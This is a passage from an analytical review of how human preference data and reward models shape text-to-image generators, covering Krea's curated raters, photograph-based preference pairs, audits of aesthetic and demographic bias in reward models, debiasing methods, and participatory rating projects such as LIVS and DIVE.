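Human selection became more important in later stages. For midtraining, the team chose the visual domains and sources it wanted, then collected images from them. It also clustered the images by content, had a vision-language model name the clusters and flag doubtful ones, and dropped several after human review. Sampling across the clusters kept common subjects and styles from crowding out rare ones.

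The small, hand-picked set for supervised fine-tuning helped correct the high saturation and texture problems of earlier versions, the same faults Krea had associated with the AI look. Krea's own model therefore had these faults before it was trained on any votes, so pooled preferences can't be their only cause.

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each visual domain, then merged the copies into one generalist. Merging worked less and less well towards the end of training because improvements in different copies began to conflict. This resembles the problem with pooled votes. Each copy can learn a consistent taste from excellent examples of, say, fashion photography or minimalist drawing, but a single model has to combine those tastes. Naming a style in the prompt helps the model keep them apart, but the difficulty remains for prompts such as "a cat", which leave the style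 open.

### Krea 2's raters

Preference optimisation for Krea 2 had two steps. The first used many automatically constructed pairs. The second, which the team calls calibration, used only judgements from people at Krea who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

Raters who have looked at thousands of a model's pictures know its recurring faults, such as an odd reflection or the flat composition it produces when a prompt is vague, and can vote against them. Pick-a-Pic's voters could not have known about these faults, because they were choosing between images from other generators in 2023.

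The disadvantage is that the raters come from one company and may resemble one another in ways that nobody has checked. Lee and colleagues describe the raters' familiarity with the model but not their age, country or training in art, so outsiders know less about them than about the 57 paid raters behind HPS v2. The team also used the votes from preference optimisation to train the aesthetic reward model for reinforcement learning, so any tastes the raters share would influence both stages.

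### Evidence for expert examples

Meta's Emu is the best-known precedent for training on a small set of images chosen by skilled people. It improved greatly on its pretrained version, which is good evidence that expert examples help, but the study didn't train the same model on votes for comparison. The closest to such a test is Salesforce's comparison of Emu with a version of SDXL tuned on Pick-a-Pic votes. The two came out roughly even, but they differed in much besides their tuning.

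Emu also shows that curated examples don't necessarily avoid the AI look. Meta asked its annotators to look for vibrant colours and strong contrast, which is similar to what Krea complains about. If experts choose glossy pictures, a model trained on them will produce glossy pictures too.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. When people vote between two generated images, the winner may still have artefacts or unnatural colours, so the vote doesn't show what a good image would look like. The researchers therefore built pairs in which a professional photograph is always the winner, so no one had to vote on them.

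The photographs came from HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, which includes images from photography platforms. The team kept photographs that were more colourful than average. A network located the most eye-catching region of each one, and an old generator repainted it, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for filling in parts of images. The repainted version was usually worse, with a distorted face or a muddled texture, and served as the loser. The rest of the picture stayed the same, so winner and loser differed mainly in the damaged region. The team discarded pairs with no visible damage and kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScores.

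Training had two stages. In the first, the generator learned to make the photographs more likely relative to its own output, which moved its images towards the look of the photographs. In the second, it trained on the 512 pairs with the standard Diffusion-DPO loss. The table compares this two-stage method with Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, about 1,700 times as many. The two generators were scored on different sets of prompts, so scores can be compared only within each generator.

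| Generator | Preference training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | LAION aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| | 851,000 voted pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| | 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| | 851,000 voted pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
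| | 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

Training on the photographs matched or beat training on the votes on every score in the table. On the newer generator, the voted pairs lowered DeQA, the measure of technical image quality, while the photographs raised it. In a user study, 18 people compared images for 60 prompts and preferred the photograph-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to both models it was tested against. Scores mostly improved as the number of photograph pairs rose from 256 to 512, then levelled off.

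These are striking results for 512 pairs, but much of the advantage comes from the training method. When Chen and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the photograph pairs with Diffusion-DPO alone, the model scored 20.74 on PickScore and 6.11 on HPSv3. Both scores were lower than those of the model trained on the voted pairs with the same loss, though its DeQA score was still higher, at 3.93.

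They also ran the full two-stage method with generated images in place of the photographs:

| Winning images (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | LAION aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Images from Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Popular images from Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

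Training on popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where people share generators and the pictures they make with them, led to higher results on every automatic score than training on professional photographs. Training on Pick-a-Pic's images did so on all but DeQA. These results don't establish that popular images are better training data, because PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 all learned from votes on generated images and may give higher scores to images with that look. The user study doesn't settle the question either, because it tested only the version trained on photographs.

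The votes also influenced the photograph pairs more than the contrast between "real data" and "preference labels" suggests. The 512 photographs were selected using PickScore, which was trained on more than half a million votes. The largest gains in the first table are on HPSv3, which was trained on the dataset the photographs came from. Chen and colleagues present their method as a complement to human judgement, not a replacement, and it looks useful in that role. When applied after Flow-GRPO, it made lighting more realistic and colours more natural, and reduced the uniformity of style that reward training had caused.

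### Whose taste, and who judged it

Krea's evidence for using in-house raters is weaker than its argument for them. It reported that public preference data made images blander and that in-house data didn't, but an outsider would need to see the same base model trained the same way on each to check this. FLUX.1 Krea also had an unusual base model, which Black Forest Labs credits with making "previously unfeasible results" possible, so some of the difference in look may come from that model and not from the raters. Krea 2 differs from its competitors in its pretraining data, network design, fine-tuning set, raters and rewards, so its success is little evidence for the effect of any one of them.

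Victor Perez, a co-founder of Krea, attributes Krea 2's results to his team's own taste. He told Fast Company that their interests are "more niche" and that they are happy to serve a smaller market. Serving a niche is reasonable for a small company whose customers can go elsewhere. In the example of the divided audience, a company that offers A improves the choice for group 1 and does no harm to group 2 as long as M is still available. If a company with most of the market made the same decision, half the users would be left with a style they value at −2.

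As evidence of FLUX.1 Krea's quality, Black Forest Labs cites "human preference assessments", in which it says the model was on a par with the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 is among the top ten text-to-image models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. These are pooled votes of the kind that Krea thinks unsuitable for judging taste, although using them to compare finished models contradicts that view less than training on them would.

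A divisive style would rank low on a leaderboard. In head-to-head votes against M, style A wins 62% of the time in group 1 and 3% in group 2, or 33% overall, even though half the audience is better off with it. Krea 2's high rank therefore suggests that its default style is far less divisive than A. Either most voters like the style, or Krea 2 wins votes on prompt following and anatomy, where people largely agree about what is better.

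Krea designed its 2025 model to be opinionated, but by 2026 it wanted tools that feel "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained", according to its introduction to Krea 2. In a talk that year, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Sangwu Lee made range of style a central goal and criticised large commercial systems for falling back on familiar compositions, such as an average-looking person in the centre of the frame. Perez similarly complained to Fast Company that developers remove many of models' creative uses by training them never to fail.

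Krea 2 users can supply one or more images as style references, and the system applies their style to a new picture while trying not to copy their subject matter. Users can set the strength of each reference, mix several, and choose how much the pictures in a batch should vary. Someone in group 2 could supply a minimalist drawing and get style B without changing what anyone else sees. Krea (2026) also released Raw, an untuned version on which people can train small add-ons to fit the model to their own material.

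This is closer to serving the groups separately than a house taste is, but users have to know what they like and find a picture of it. For a short prompt without a reference, the prompt expander and an aesthetic reward trained on in-house votes still influence everyone's results. Krea's stated plans in 2025 included personalisation, according to Weights & Biases. Since then, Krea has withdrawn FLUX.1 Krea from its own app and made Krea 3, a model built mainly for editing images, the default. When that change took effect, Krea 3's API did not yet accept style references.

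## Two audits of reward models: which images and which people they favour

Krea's evidence of bias in automatic scores came mainly from the LAION aesthetics predictor. Two studies from 2026 examined more of the scores that developers use to train and compare generators. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, by Guo, Qian and colleagues, tested whether generators and reward models accept an ugly picture when the user asks for one. *Bias at the End of the Score*, by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, tested whether scores depend on the apparent race and gender of the people in a picture.

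### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues started with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they sampled two to four of twelve visual qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion. They took descriptions of a bad result on each quality from the rating guidelines for VisionReward, an existing preference dataset. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, then combined the caption and these descriptions into a new prompt. One such prompt was for a picture with no background detail, poor lighting and a lot of noise. The team meant these as requests an artist might make on purpose, and excluded accidental errors and unsafe content.

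Ten generators each made a plain image from the original caption and a requested image from the new prompt. Qwen3-VL then judged which of the two fitted the new prompt better. Qwen3-VL had also written the prompts, but its judgements agreed well with human raters' (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO, did worst. About 64% of the time, the image it made from the new prompt fitted that prompt no better than its plain image did, even though the plain image's prompt didn't mention the requested qualities.

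The table shows how conventionally attractive the requested images were. The scores come from HPSv3, which received only the original caption, so a faithful generator should have a low score and a large drop.

| Generator | Tuning | HPSv3 score of requested image | Change from plain image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | Probably some aesthetic tuning | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 12.8 | −1.1 |
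| PrefFlux | Prompt following | 10.2 | −2.8 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| SDXL | Base model | 4.4 | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | Strong aesthetic tuning | 7.1 | −4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 6.5 | −5.2 |
| – tuned with Flow-GRPO | Object checks (GenEval) | 6.6 | −4.9 |
| – tuned with Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Not public | 2.7 | −9.4 |

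DanceFlux's result is surprising because, in Xue and colleagues' tests, adding CLIP as a reward had improved its scores on GenEval's prompts about objects. Evidently a generator can become more accurate about what is in a picture while failing to follow requests about how the picture should look.

FLUX.1 Krea did best in the FLUX family, which fits Krea's claim that training a model on one company's definite taste does less damage than training it on the pooled preferences of many people. But Guo and colleagues point out that FLUX.1 Krea started from a different, less tuned base model and may have had lighter preference training.

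DanceFlux and Playground succeeded significantly less often than the models they were compared with, but the PickScore-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not. Its requested images were prettier than the base model's, but the requested image fitted the new prompt better than the plain one about equally often for both models.

### How reward models score the requested images

The team then gave reward models the new prompt with both images and checked whether they scored the better-fitting image higher, using Qwen3-VL's choices as the correct answers. MPS is another reward model trained on human preferences, while CLIP and BLIP had no preference training.

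| Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 |
| CLIP | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| HPS v1 | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| MPS | 70.6 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |

The other statistics in the paper imply that the correct answer was nearly always the requested image. A score that favoured ugly pictures would therefore have done very well, so CLIP's and BLIP's results don't prove that their scores reflected the details of the prompts. HPSv3's accuracy is easier to interpret because it was below 50%, which means that HPSv3 usually scored the conventional picture higher even when the prompt asked for something else.

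In one pair, HPSv3 gave a score of 11.56 to the plain image and 0.17 to the noisy, badly lit image requested in the prompt. With $\beta = 1$, ideal tuning on HPSv3 would multiply the ratio of the plain image's probability to the requested image's by $e^{11.56-0.17}$, or about 88,000, compared with the reference model. A much stronger penalty for departing from the reference model would limit this shift, but also any improvement the developer wanted.

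DanceFlux's reward was HPS v2.1, which did little better than chance on these pairs, while PickScore got 85% of them right. That may explain why DanceFlux failed to follow so many requests and the PickScore-tuned model didn't. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers only two generators, and they come from different families.

PickScore, HPS v2.1, MPS and ImageReward all start from CLIP or BLIP, and all four did worse than both. Preference training seems to have weakened an ability that their underlying networks already had. The comparison doesn't cover HPSv3, which has a different base.

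### Anger, blur and Edvard Munch

Prompts that combine several kinds of ugliness are long and unusual, so Guo and colleagues also ran a simpler test. They generated pictures of happy people and used Nano Banana to change only the expression to anger, fear or sadness. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose it 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

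The image generator DanceFlux shows the corresponding fault. The team wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion, then used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed it. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while FLUX.1 Dev scored about 0.5 for both, so a lack of ability can't fully explain DanceFlux's low score on angry faces.

The audit also included real photographs. The team selected 2,928 with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects from AVA, the collection of contest photographs that supplied much of the LAION predictor's training data. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one with the effect and one without. Another generator made a clean picture from the caption without the effect. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that included the effect. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, it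 rated the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher where the effect imitated degraded film. Because one picture is a photograph and the other is generated, the effect may not be the only cause of the gap.

About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset for studying individual taste in art, averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would put them tenth of twelve on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard used other prompts. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, and Guo and colleagues' conference poster gives 1.73 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*. HPSv3 wasn't built to measure artistic worth, but a generator trained on it would learn to avoid pictures that look like these.

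### The argument from autonomy

Guo and colleagues don't regard these results as technical failures. The reward models find pictures that people generally like, as their developers intended, and the paper's objection is to that aim. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reward model trained on pooled preferences represents an average person, who may not resemble any actual user.
2. People use image generators as creative tools, so a generator works as an extension of the user's own agency.
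3. Such a tool may follow general taste by default, but it should follow the user's wishes when the user states them.
4. Deliberately ugly or disturbing pictures are a legitimate form of expression. The Dada movement, for example, used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War.
5. Generators tuned to general taste often override explicit requests for such pictures.
6. Developers make this choice during training, where users can't contest it, and users may gradually adapt their own taste to what the generator produces.

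The poster concludes from this that developers should stop treating one standard of beauty as right for everyone. It recommends a control that lets users set how strongly general preferences apply, more diverse annotators, and openness about what a model was trained to maximise.

The third premise is hard to dispute for harmless pictures. The argument depends heavily on the fifth, which the experiments support for DanceFlux and Playground but not for every tuned model. The experiments make a good case against heavy tuning on a reward model that can't recognise unconventional requests, but they don't show that preference training always has this effect.

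The last premise has less support. The paper says users adapt to the model, which it calls "reversed alignment", but the team didn't study any users over time. Guo and colleagues also suspect that developers exclude unpleasant pictures to protect their reputations, but a test of outputs can't establish this. Users can still switch to Nano Banana, which handled both kinds of prompt well. Guo and colleagues cite its results as evidence that a wider range needn't make conventional pictures worse, but the availability of such a model also weakens their claim that users have lost the ability to dissent.

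They also borrow Nguyen's (2024) idea of "value capture", in which a simple measure, such as a step count or a grade average, replaces the richer value it was supposed to track. Developers who start out wanting attractive pictures and end up wanting high scores fit this description closely, and over-optimisation is then the technical result of the same mistake.

### When the user has stated no wish

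When a user types only "a cat", the generator has to choose a style. A popular style is a sensible choice, as the compromise style M was for the divided audience, and Guo and colleagues accept that general preferences are a reasonable default.

They answer the objection that a developer should please the majority by saying that minorities shouldn't have to give up what they want, and that serving them doesn't make the majority worse off. This is convincing for explicit requests, because the generator can give each person something different. It is much less convincing for a prompt like "a cat", where the generator can't tell the two groups apart and any single default will suit some users better than others.

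Almost all the evidence concerns explicit requests. The paintings come closest to testing a default, because their captions weren't written to ask for ugliness and HPSv3 still scored many of them poorly. But this tests a reward model, and the team didn't measure whether generators' defaults suit people who don't state their preferences. Measuring that would require users with different tastes to judge pictures made from their own short prompts.

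A popular default is easier to defend if anyone who dislikes it can ask for something else, but with DanceFlux, asking made no difference in about 64% of cases.

### Optimising a picture for its score

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied a different kind of preference, which users are even less likely to have requested. Their optimisation test used ReNO, a method that improves a picture without changing the generator. It adjusts the starting noise $\varepsilon$ in small steps:

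$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\big[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,p),p)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $p$ the prompt and $R$ the reward model. The step size is $\eta$, $K$ regularises the noise, and $\lambda$ weights the reward. After 100 steps, the changes in the picture show what the reward model favours. The team used three generators that need only one denoising step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

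Optimising a picture for any reward might change it in unwanted ways, even if the reward had no social bias. The team therefore included a baseline called Incompression, which scores an image by its amount of fine detail and is not trained on human judgements or captioned pictures.

The test for sexualisation used prompts such as "full body photo of a female person" and added ordinary activities such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier checked whether the pictures contained sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of such content by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest average rise in unsafe content, 25 points, came from PickScore with PixArt-α.

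### The drift towards White faces

The test on race needed starting pictures of people of different apparent races, although the prompt mentioned no race. The team first made reference pictures with explicit prompts, such as one for an Asian female doctor. It then searched for starting noise that would give a similar picture from a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". ReNO then raised the reward from that starting point under the same neutral prompt.

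The team classified the people before and after optimisation by comparing each picture's CLIP representation with averages for portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. The table shows the percentage of pictures in each starting group that the classifier labelled White after optimisation.

| Reward | Asian at start | Black at start | Latino at start | White at start |
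|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| LAION aesthetics | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
| Incompression | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

Averaged over the three non-White groups, 89.2% of pictures became White with HPS v2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. PickScore and the LAION predictor are close to the baseline average of about 20%. The drift towards White faces is therefore a strong effect of particular reward models, not a general result of optimising for preference. PickScore even turned 16.1% of the pictures that started as White into ones the classifier labelled Black.

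More than 39% of the pictures that initially showed women changed to show men under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP.

The exact percentages depend on an imperfect classifier. CLIP is one of the rewards in the test and the basis of HPS v2, so the classifier may share some of their biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* acknowledges in its supplement that apparent race is a crude substitute for identity and that unsafe-content classifiers have biases of their own. It also tested only one-step generators, and changed the noise instead of training the generator. Methods such as Flow-GRPO follow similar rewards but penalise departures from the reference model, so the size of the drift could be quite different.

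### Matched faces and occupational statistics

The counterfactual test involved no optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues took three existing datasets of matched pictures, in which the people differ mainly in race or gender, and scored each picture with the same prompt. They then used regression to separate the effects of race, gender and their combination. The scores were standardised, so a gender effect of 0.5 for "nurse" would mean pictures of women scored half a standard deviation higher than matching pictures of men.

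Differences by gender were largest for prompts that named occupations. In CausalFace, a dataset of synthetic faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences named occupations. The effect was weaker in a dataset whose pictures also showed uniforms and workplaces, probably because these gave the reward models other evidence that the picture matched the prompt.

Reward models also tended to score images of men or women higher for occupations in which that gender is the majority, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while the reverse did not hold. A picture of a male nurse may thus score lower because it is atypical, even though it matches the prompt just as well.

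HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked them highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. That drop would be expected from a score that only reproduced flattering stereotypes, but HPS v2 and ImageReward didn't show it.

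### Raters, networks and the images they saw

A reward model can acquire a bias from its raters, from the network it started with, or from the images in the comparisons. If raters prefer pictures of White people, the reward model will learn that preference from their votes. A reward model built on a CLIP-type network starts with associations that the network learned from captioned web images. The images being compared can introduce a bias even if every rater is indifferent to race.

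Suppose one generator makes sharper pictures than another, and raters always choose the sharper one. The sharper generator shows White people in 90% of its pictures, the other in 60%. In 36% of pairs (0.9 × 0.4), only the sharper picture shows a White person, and in 6% (0.1 × 0.6), only the other one does. When only one picture in a pair shows a White person, raters therefore choose that picture 86% of the time. A reward model could learn from these votes to score White faces higher, although no rater preferred them. Other raters who ignored race and chose the sharper picture would produce the same votes.

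The audit can separate some of these causes. Incompression shows roughly how much pictures drift without a learned reward, so most of the change under HPS v2 must come from the reward model. PickScore and HPS v2 both grew out of CLIP-type networks, but HPS v2 drifted towards White faces far more than CLIP did, while PickScore drifted less than CLIP, so a bias inherited from CLIP can't explain the whole difference. The optimisation wasn't equally strong for every reward, but PickScore's was evidently strong enough to change pictures, since it caused the largest increase in sexualised content.

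That leaves the difference between the two preference datasets. The audit can't separate the raters' influence from the images', because Pick-a-Pic and the HPS v2 data had different voters, prompts, generators and instructions. PickScore's tendency to undress women may reflect what the app's users chose, what its generators tended to produce, or both. Earlier research cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, so the app's filters did not keep illegal sexual content out.

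To separate the causes, researchers would need to show matched pictures to several groups of raters, or train the same network on different people's votes on the same images. LIVS and DIVE recruit different raters, which addresses only the part of the bias that comes from the votes.

### Removing a direction from the reward

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (2026) proposes a repair that doesn't require new votes. It works on an image's features, the list of numbers from which a CLIP-based reward model calculates the score. The method trains a simple classifier, a linear probe, to find the direction $d$ among these features that best predicts apparent race or gender. With $d$ scaled to length 1, it replaces the features $z$ with

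$$z' = z - (z\cdot d)\,d$$

This orthogonal projection removes the part of $z$ that lies along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Two images whose features differ only along $d$ then get the same score. If there are several demographic directions, the method removes them all. Finding the directions requires demographic labels once, but the preference training that follows doesn't need them.

On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method restored most of the variety in race and gender that preference training had removed, while preserving image quality and prompt following. The measure of variety was entropy, which for two groups is 1 bit at a 50–50 split and 0.47 bits at 90–10.

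This approach is attractive because developers can apply it to reward models they already have. But restoring what preference training removed only brings a generator back towards its starting point, which may be badly skewed. A linear projection can also miss information that the features encode nonlinearly. It only removes directions that someone has thought to look for, so filtering out race and gender wouldn't stop HPSv3 from giving a blurred photograph a low score.

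### Preferring a set of images

An older method, *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024), addresses the skew in the original generator. The "population" in its "population-level" alignment is a set of generated images, not raters. The bias appears only across many pictures, not in a single picture of a male doctor, so a vote between two single images can't express a preference for balance. In their test, SDXL showed women in only 6 of 100 pictures of a doctor and in none of 100 pictures of an engineer.

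PopAlign therefore compares sets of images. The losing set is generated from a neutral prompt such as "engineer", and the winning set from prompts that name a gender or race, such as "female engineer" or "Asian male engineer". In training, all the images are paired with the neutral prompt. Classifiers remove images in which the person's apparent gender or race is wrong or unclear. The developers decided in advance that the varied set should win, so nobody has to vote on which is better.

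Training uses DPO's formula with sets in place of single images. The generator makes its images independently, so a set's probability is the product of its images' probabilities. As in Diffusion-DPO, Jensen's inequality lets training work on one image and one denoising step at a time. Training makes images from winning sets more likely and images from losing sets less likely, relative to a running average. If the winning set is half men and the losing set is 94% men, training lowers the probability of pictures of men more often than it raises it, and does the opposite for pictures of women.

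Li and colleagues trained SDXL on 300 neutral prompts and tested it on 100 others, generating 100 images for each. They measured the distance between the mix of people in those images and an ideal mix, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 |
| SDXL with PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 |
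| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 |

If the ideal is an even split between men and women, a gender discrepancy of 0.417 corresponds to a split of roughly 80–20, and 0.184 to 63–37. People who compared sets of five images generally judged PopAlign's fairer and about equal in quality. The model still followed prompts that named an identity 98.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% before.

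In the third row, training SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's votes did not make the people in its images less varied by these measures, and the gender balance improved. This fits the weak effect of PickScore on race in the noise test from the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. It is also a reason not to assume that every form of preference training narrows who appears in the pictures.

PopAlign's classifiers recognise only two genders and a fixed list of races, so the method can't balance groups outside those categories. Stronger balancing also tends to reduce image quality. For some prompts, people disagree about the right mix. Li and colleagues give the example of "the president of the United States in the 1800s", for which a balanced set of pictures would be historically wrong.

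## LIVS and DIVE: choosing the raters deliberately

Two projects from 2025 decided beforehand whose judgements to collect, whereas PopAlign's developers decided for themselves which mix of people a generator should show. LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces) worked with community organisations in Montreal on pictures of streets, parks and squares. DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), from Google, recruited about equal numbers of people from each of 30 demographic groups to judge harmful images. "Intersectional" here means that the researchers looked at combinations of traits, such as age and ethnicity.

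### Agreeing on criteria in Montreal

*MID-Space*, an earlier paper on the Montreal project, argues that people who can make pictures of a proposed public space have disproportionate influence over what a city builds. The team wanted to give marginalised residents an image generator that reflects their ideas of a good public space.

For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) contacted 100 organisations, including neighbourhood councils, disability charities, faith groups and youth groups, and 30 took part. Over two years, the team held 11 workshops and 34 interviews, and paid the participants.

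In six of the workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions, which produced 634 concepts. Merging similar ones reduced these to 35. Participants then ranked and refined the list in another workshop and the interviews, which left six criteria:

- accessibility: people of all abilities can use the space, with the help of ramps or clear signs, for example
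- safety: freedom from crime, hazards and harassment
- comfort: seating, shade, shelter and cleanliness
- invitingness: greenery, open layouts and other features that encourage people to stay
- inclusivity: no exclusionary design, and support for cultural and religious needs
- diversity: a range of uses, and different groups of people in the picture

Mushkani (2026) says in his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, that the choice depended on importance and local relevance as well as on how often people mentioned a concept. This gives rarely mentioned needs a better chance, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever does the merging.

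Residents also wrote 440 of the prompts, in small groups that each included a computer scientist and an urban architect. A language model wrote about 2,900 more. SDXL generated up to 20 images per prompt, and a program kept the four that differed most.

### Eighteen people and 37,710 comparisons

Eighteen participants compared the images. Each comparison showed two images and a random three of the six criteria, because people in a trial had found it hard to judge all six at once. For each criterion, the rater moved a slider between −1 for the left image and 1 for the right, with 0 as neutral. The instructions asked for personal opinions, not objective assessments, and told raters to disregard any people in the pictures, which must have made diversity hard to judge.

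This produced 37,710 usable comparisons, or about 2,100 per person. The team used 35,510 of them to fine-tune SDXL with Diffusion-DPO. This method needs a single winner for each pair, so after two years of work on six separate criteria, the team had to merge them. The image that won on most of the three criteria became the winner, however small the margins. Suppose a rater slightly prefers the left image for comfort and invitingness, at −0.1 each, and strongly prefers the right one for accessibility, at 1. The left image wins by two criteria to one, although the average slider position is 0.27 in favour of the right.

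In a final workshop, participants compared the tuned model's images with the original SDXL's. They preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. (The *LIVS* paper gives the total as 2,200, but the counts add up to 2,100, the figure in the thesis.) Participants chose the tuned model in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but they had no preference in just over half of all comparisons.

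The improvement was greatest for comfort and invitingness, which had the most votes in the training data. Walkways became clearer and seating better, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently. Given a prompt for a shopping mall with ramps, a version tuned only on accessibility votes added more stairs. Votes can't correct this if neither image in a pair has a usable ramp.

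### Neutral answers and differences between residents

Participants gave neutral answers most often when judging inclusivity and diversity. They said these qualities often depend on subtle or symbolic details that generated images don't show clearly. Neutral answers were also more common for prompts written by the language model than for those written by residents, probably because the model's prompts had less local detail and produced less distinctive images.

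A neutral answer can mean that the images look alike, that the criterion isn't visible, or that each image has advantages that balance out. Mushkani found that neutral answers were more common when the images were similar or of poor quality. For inclusivity and diversity, however, they remained common even when the images were good and clearly different. He argues that a city should respond to such cases with discussion rather than more training. That seems right when residents disagree about what inclusion requires, but if the picture doesn't show the relevant feature, a better picture would help more.

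Raters with mobility difficulties generally gave lower scores for accessibility and safety than the other raters. Some of them also preferred the tuned model more often, but no single demographic trait explained who preferred it. With 18 raters, many combinations of traits can include only one or two people, so these differences are suggestive at best.

Two people who joined late and missed the workshops that settled the criteria showed no preference between the models. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that they may have seen less improvement because they were less involved. Two people are very little evidence, but if the tuned model looks better mainly to people who helped define "better", other residents of Montreal may not notice the difference.

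### DIVE's thirty groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, chose raters by demographic traits instead of through a network of organisations. They combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to make 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content.

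The categories are broad. The South Asian group includes Southeast Asians, the East Asian group includes people from the Middle East, and the oldest age group covers everyone aged 44 or over. Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 707 recruits, of whom 637 passed the quality checks.

The raters judged 1,000 images, each with its prompt, from a public challenge to find harmless-sounding prompts that led to harmful pictures. Of these, 300 were potentially sexually explicit, 250 violent and 450 biased, such as a stereotyped picture of "a group of typical scientists". The team favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so DIVE contains far more disputed cases than ordinary use would produce.

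Each person rated about 50 images. The prompt appeared first, and the image stayed hidden until the rater chose to see it. Raters scored how harmful the image was to them and how harmful they thought others would find it, each on a five-point scale. They could also answer "unsure", give reasons or skip the image. The table shows average scores, where 0 is not at all harmful and 4 is completely harmful.

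| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

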